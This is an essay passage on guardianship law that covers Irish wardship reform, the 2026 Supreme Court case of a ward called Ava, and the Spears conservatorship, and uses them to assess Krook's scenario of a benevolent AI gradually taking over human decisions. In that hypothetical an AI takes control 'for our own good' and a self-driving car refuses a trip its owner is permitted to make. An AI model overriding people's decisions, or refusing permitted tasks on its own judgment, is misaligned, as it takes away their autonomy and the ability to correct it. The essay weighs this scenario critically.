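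The change in the law made a real difference to others. PILA's *Irish Court Confirms Marriage Rights for Adults with Intellectual Disabilities* (2025) reports the case of a man in his forties with an intellectual disability who had been with his partner for more than twenty years. While he was a ward, the High Court temporarily prevented him from marrying her, and the couple held a symbolic ceremony instead. After the law changed, his care home asked a court to declare that he lacked the capacity to marry. The judge refused because the home had not overcome the presumption that he had capacity.

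The few interviewees who had left wardship spoke of freedom, but also of anxiety about having to make decisions. The National Disability Authority recommends helping people build their "decision-making muscle", because someone may be capable of handling money and still have no experience of it. An American judge could easily mistake a nervous applicant's inexperience for incapacity.

### Who tells the judge what Ava wants?

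The Irish Supreme Court gave its first ruling on the 2015 Act in October 2026. The case concerned a woman the judges called Ava, born in 1996, who has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. Her committee was a public official, the General Solicitor, who instructed a lawyer to apply for Ava's discharge and to ask for a representative from the state's panel. The High Court agreed.

Ava seems to have wanted a relative to take the role, but accounts differ on which one. Her half-sister, a social worker, said that Ava had agreed to her taking it, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal potentially significant to wards of court* (2026). Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that the half-sister argued that Ava wanted her father. The half-sister also argued that Ava needed her own lawyer, because the existing one took instructions only from the General Solicitor.

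The Supreme Court rejected the demand for a separate lawyer. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that a ward has no legal capacity to instruct a lawyer independently, and that her committee is not a separate party with interests of its own. But the committee must find out what Ava wants, as far as possible, and make sure the court hears it. The judges found that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles and ordered it to hear the application for a representative again.

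The duty to report Ava's wishes is valuable, but it can still leave an official who disagrees with her to explain her side to the judge. Ava is in much the same position as Spears in 2008, since the finding that she can't manage her affairs also prevents her from choosing who will argue that she can. Judges can reduce the problem by asking the person directly. In the 66 hearings that the National Disability Authority observed, judges routinely invited the person to speak, but 26 people were absent and the average hearing lasted 26 minutes.

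### A conservatorship over everyone

Krook uses guardianship as a model for how advanced AI could in effect place the whole human race under a conservatorship "for our own good". Krook supposes that AI becomes far better than people at most decisions and sincerely acts in their interests. People would first let it choose their music and dates, then their jobs, homes and politicians. Eventually, deciding anything for oneself would be irrational because the result would be worse. Employers and public bodies would also come to prefer the AI's decisions to human ones.

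Krook thinks that no benefit could make up for this. He compares people in such a world to the "happy slaves" whom slave owners in the American South cited to defend slavery. Contentment does not justify captivity, and the captive's contentment may not be real. He also warns that people would lose the ability to decide, just as unused muscles waste away. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, though a survey like that can't establish that AI caused the difference. The anxious former wards in Ireland may better illustrate what happens to people when somebody else makes their decisions for years.

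A guardianship court considers whether a person can understand and make a decision, not whether someone else would make a better one. A good fund manager would invest most people's savings more wisely than they do, but no court would make him their conservator. Krook writes that the AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over because people would make worse decisions than it would. No guardianship court applies that test, so the legal comparison fails. An adult who can manage a bank account does not lose that ability when AI improves.

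A legislature could adopt a different test for decisions that endanger other people. Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. If machines crash far less often than people do, a legislature might ban human driving, and even Mill could accept that as protection for others. But it is hard paternalism for a car to refuse to drive in the rain to protect a passenger who understands the risk.

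In practice, nobody would need to file a petition. People would hand over one decision at a time, like the woman in Łaszewska-Hellrigel's example whose door sensor gradually became a surveillance system. At first this would be closer to a power of attorney than a conservatorship, because each person would agree to it and could take the decision back. It would become an override once people could no longer realistically take the decision back, for instance if insurers refused to cover anyone who ignored the AI's medical advice. Without a court order, there would be nothing to appeal and no date for a review.

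It is also unclear who could petition to end it. Spears got out because a judge, a new lawyer and a crowd of protesters, all outside her conservatorship, could help her. If everyone were under the same conservator, the judge might rely on it to weigh the evidence and the lawyer might rely on it to write the petition. The petitioners would also have the same problem as the woman whose guardian pays all her bills. They would have to show that people could manage without the conservator, and after a generation without practice, people might not be able to.

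In Krook's scenario, the AI would act in people's best interests, yet he also says that nothing can compensate for losing autonomy. If the second claim is true, an AI that understood people's interests would refuse to take over, or would hand decisions back, as good guardians are supposed to do. Krook could answer that people would insist on the convenience, and that an AI that respected their wishes would have to comply. That is possible, but then the danger comes from what people choose, and the Spears case is a poor analogy. She never chose her conservator, she objected to him, and he profited from the arrangement, so her experience is better evidence against a guardian with a conflict of interest than against a perfect one.

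Two precautions would make sense even to someone who finds the scenario far-fetched. Any authority a person gives an AI over important decisions should expire after a fixed time unless the person renews it. Courts should also keep enough judges and staff who can decide cases without AI, so that someone can hear a complaint about the system without consulting it.

### Standing to define a good life

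A guardian who follows a person's best interests needs some idea of what a good life is, and so does an AI system that tries to improve its users' lives. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes building systems that support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Its contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that would build such systems. The paper recognises that this approach could become paternalistic if a system contains hidden values, pushes users towards a narrow set of goals and calls the result benevolent.

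They argue that users and communities should decide what the system aims at. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help them live up to their own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those goals. They also want many centres of oversight instead of a single authority on human welfare.

This is much the same change Ireland made when it replaced best interests with will and preferences, and it runs into similar difficulties. Users and their communities may disagree. A young woman may want to go to university while her religious community wants her AI tutor to discourage her. If she is an adult, her wishes should prevail, because letting the community decide would make it her guardian without it having gone to court. A user may also disagree with their own earlier instructions, like the gambler who asked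 a betting site to refuse his money. A system could honour the earlier choice for a day or a week, but if the user is still asking to be left alone after a month, it should comply.

The young man who needs two carers can't consent to anything, so somebody else has to decide what a good life is for him. The judge in his case heard that he enjoys being around other people and makes them happy. His mother knows this from living with him, and a court can hear a challenge to her decisions and replace her if she ignores what he enjoys. A company that sold him a companion robot would have neither her knowledge nor her duties, and should have no standing to decide that the robot gives him enough companionship.
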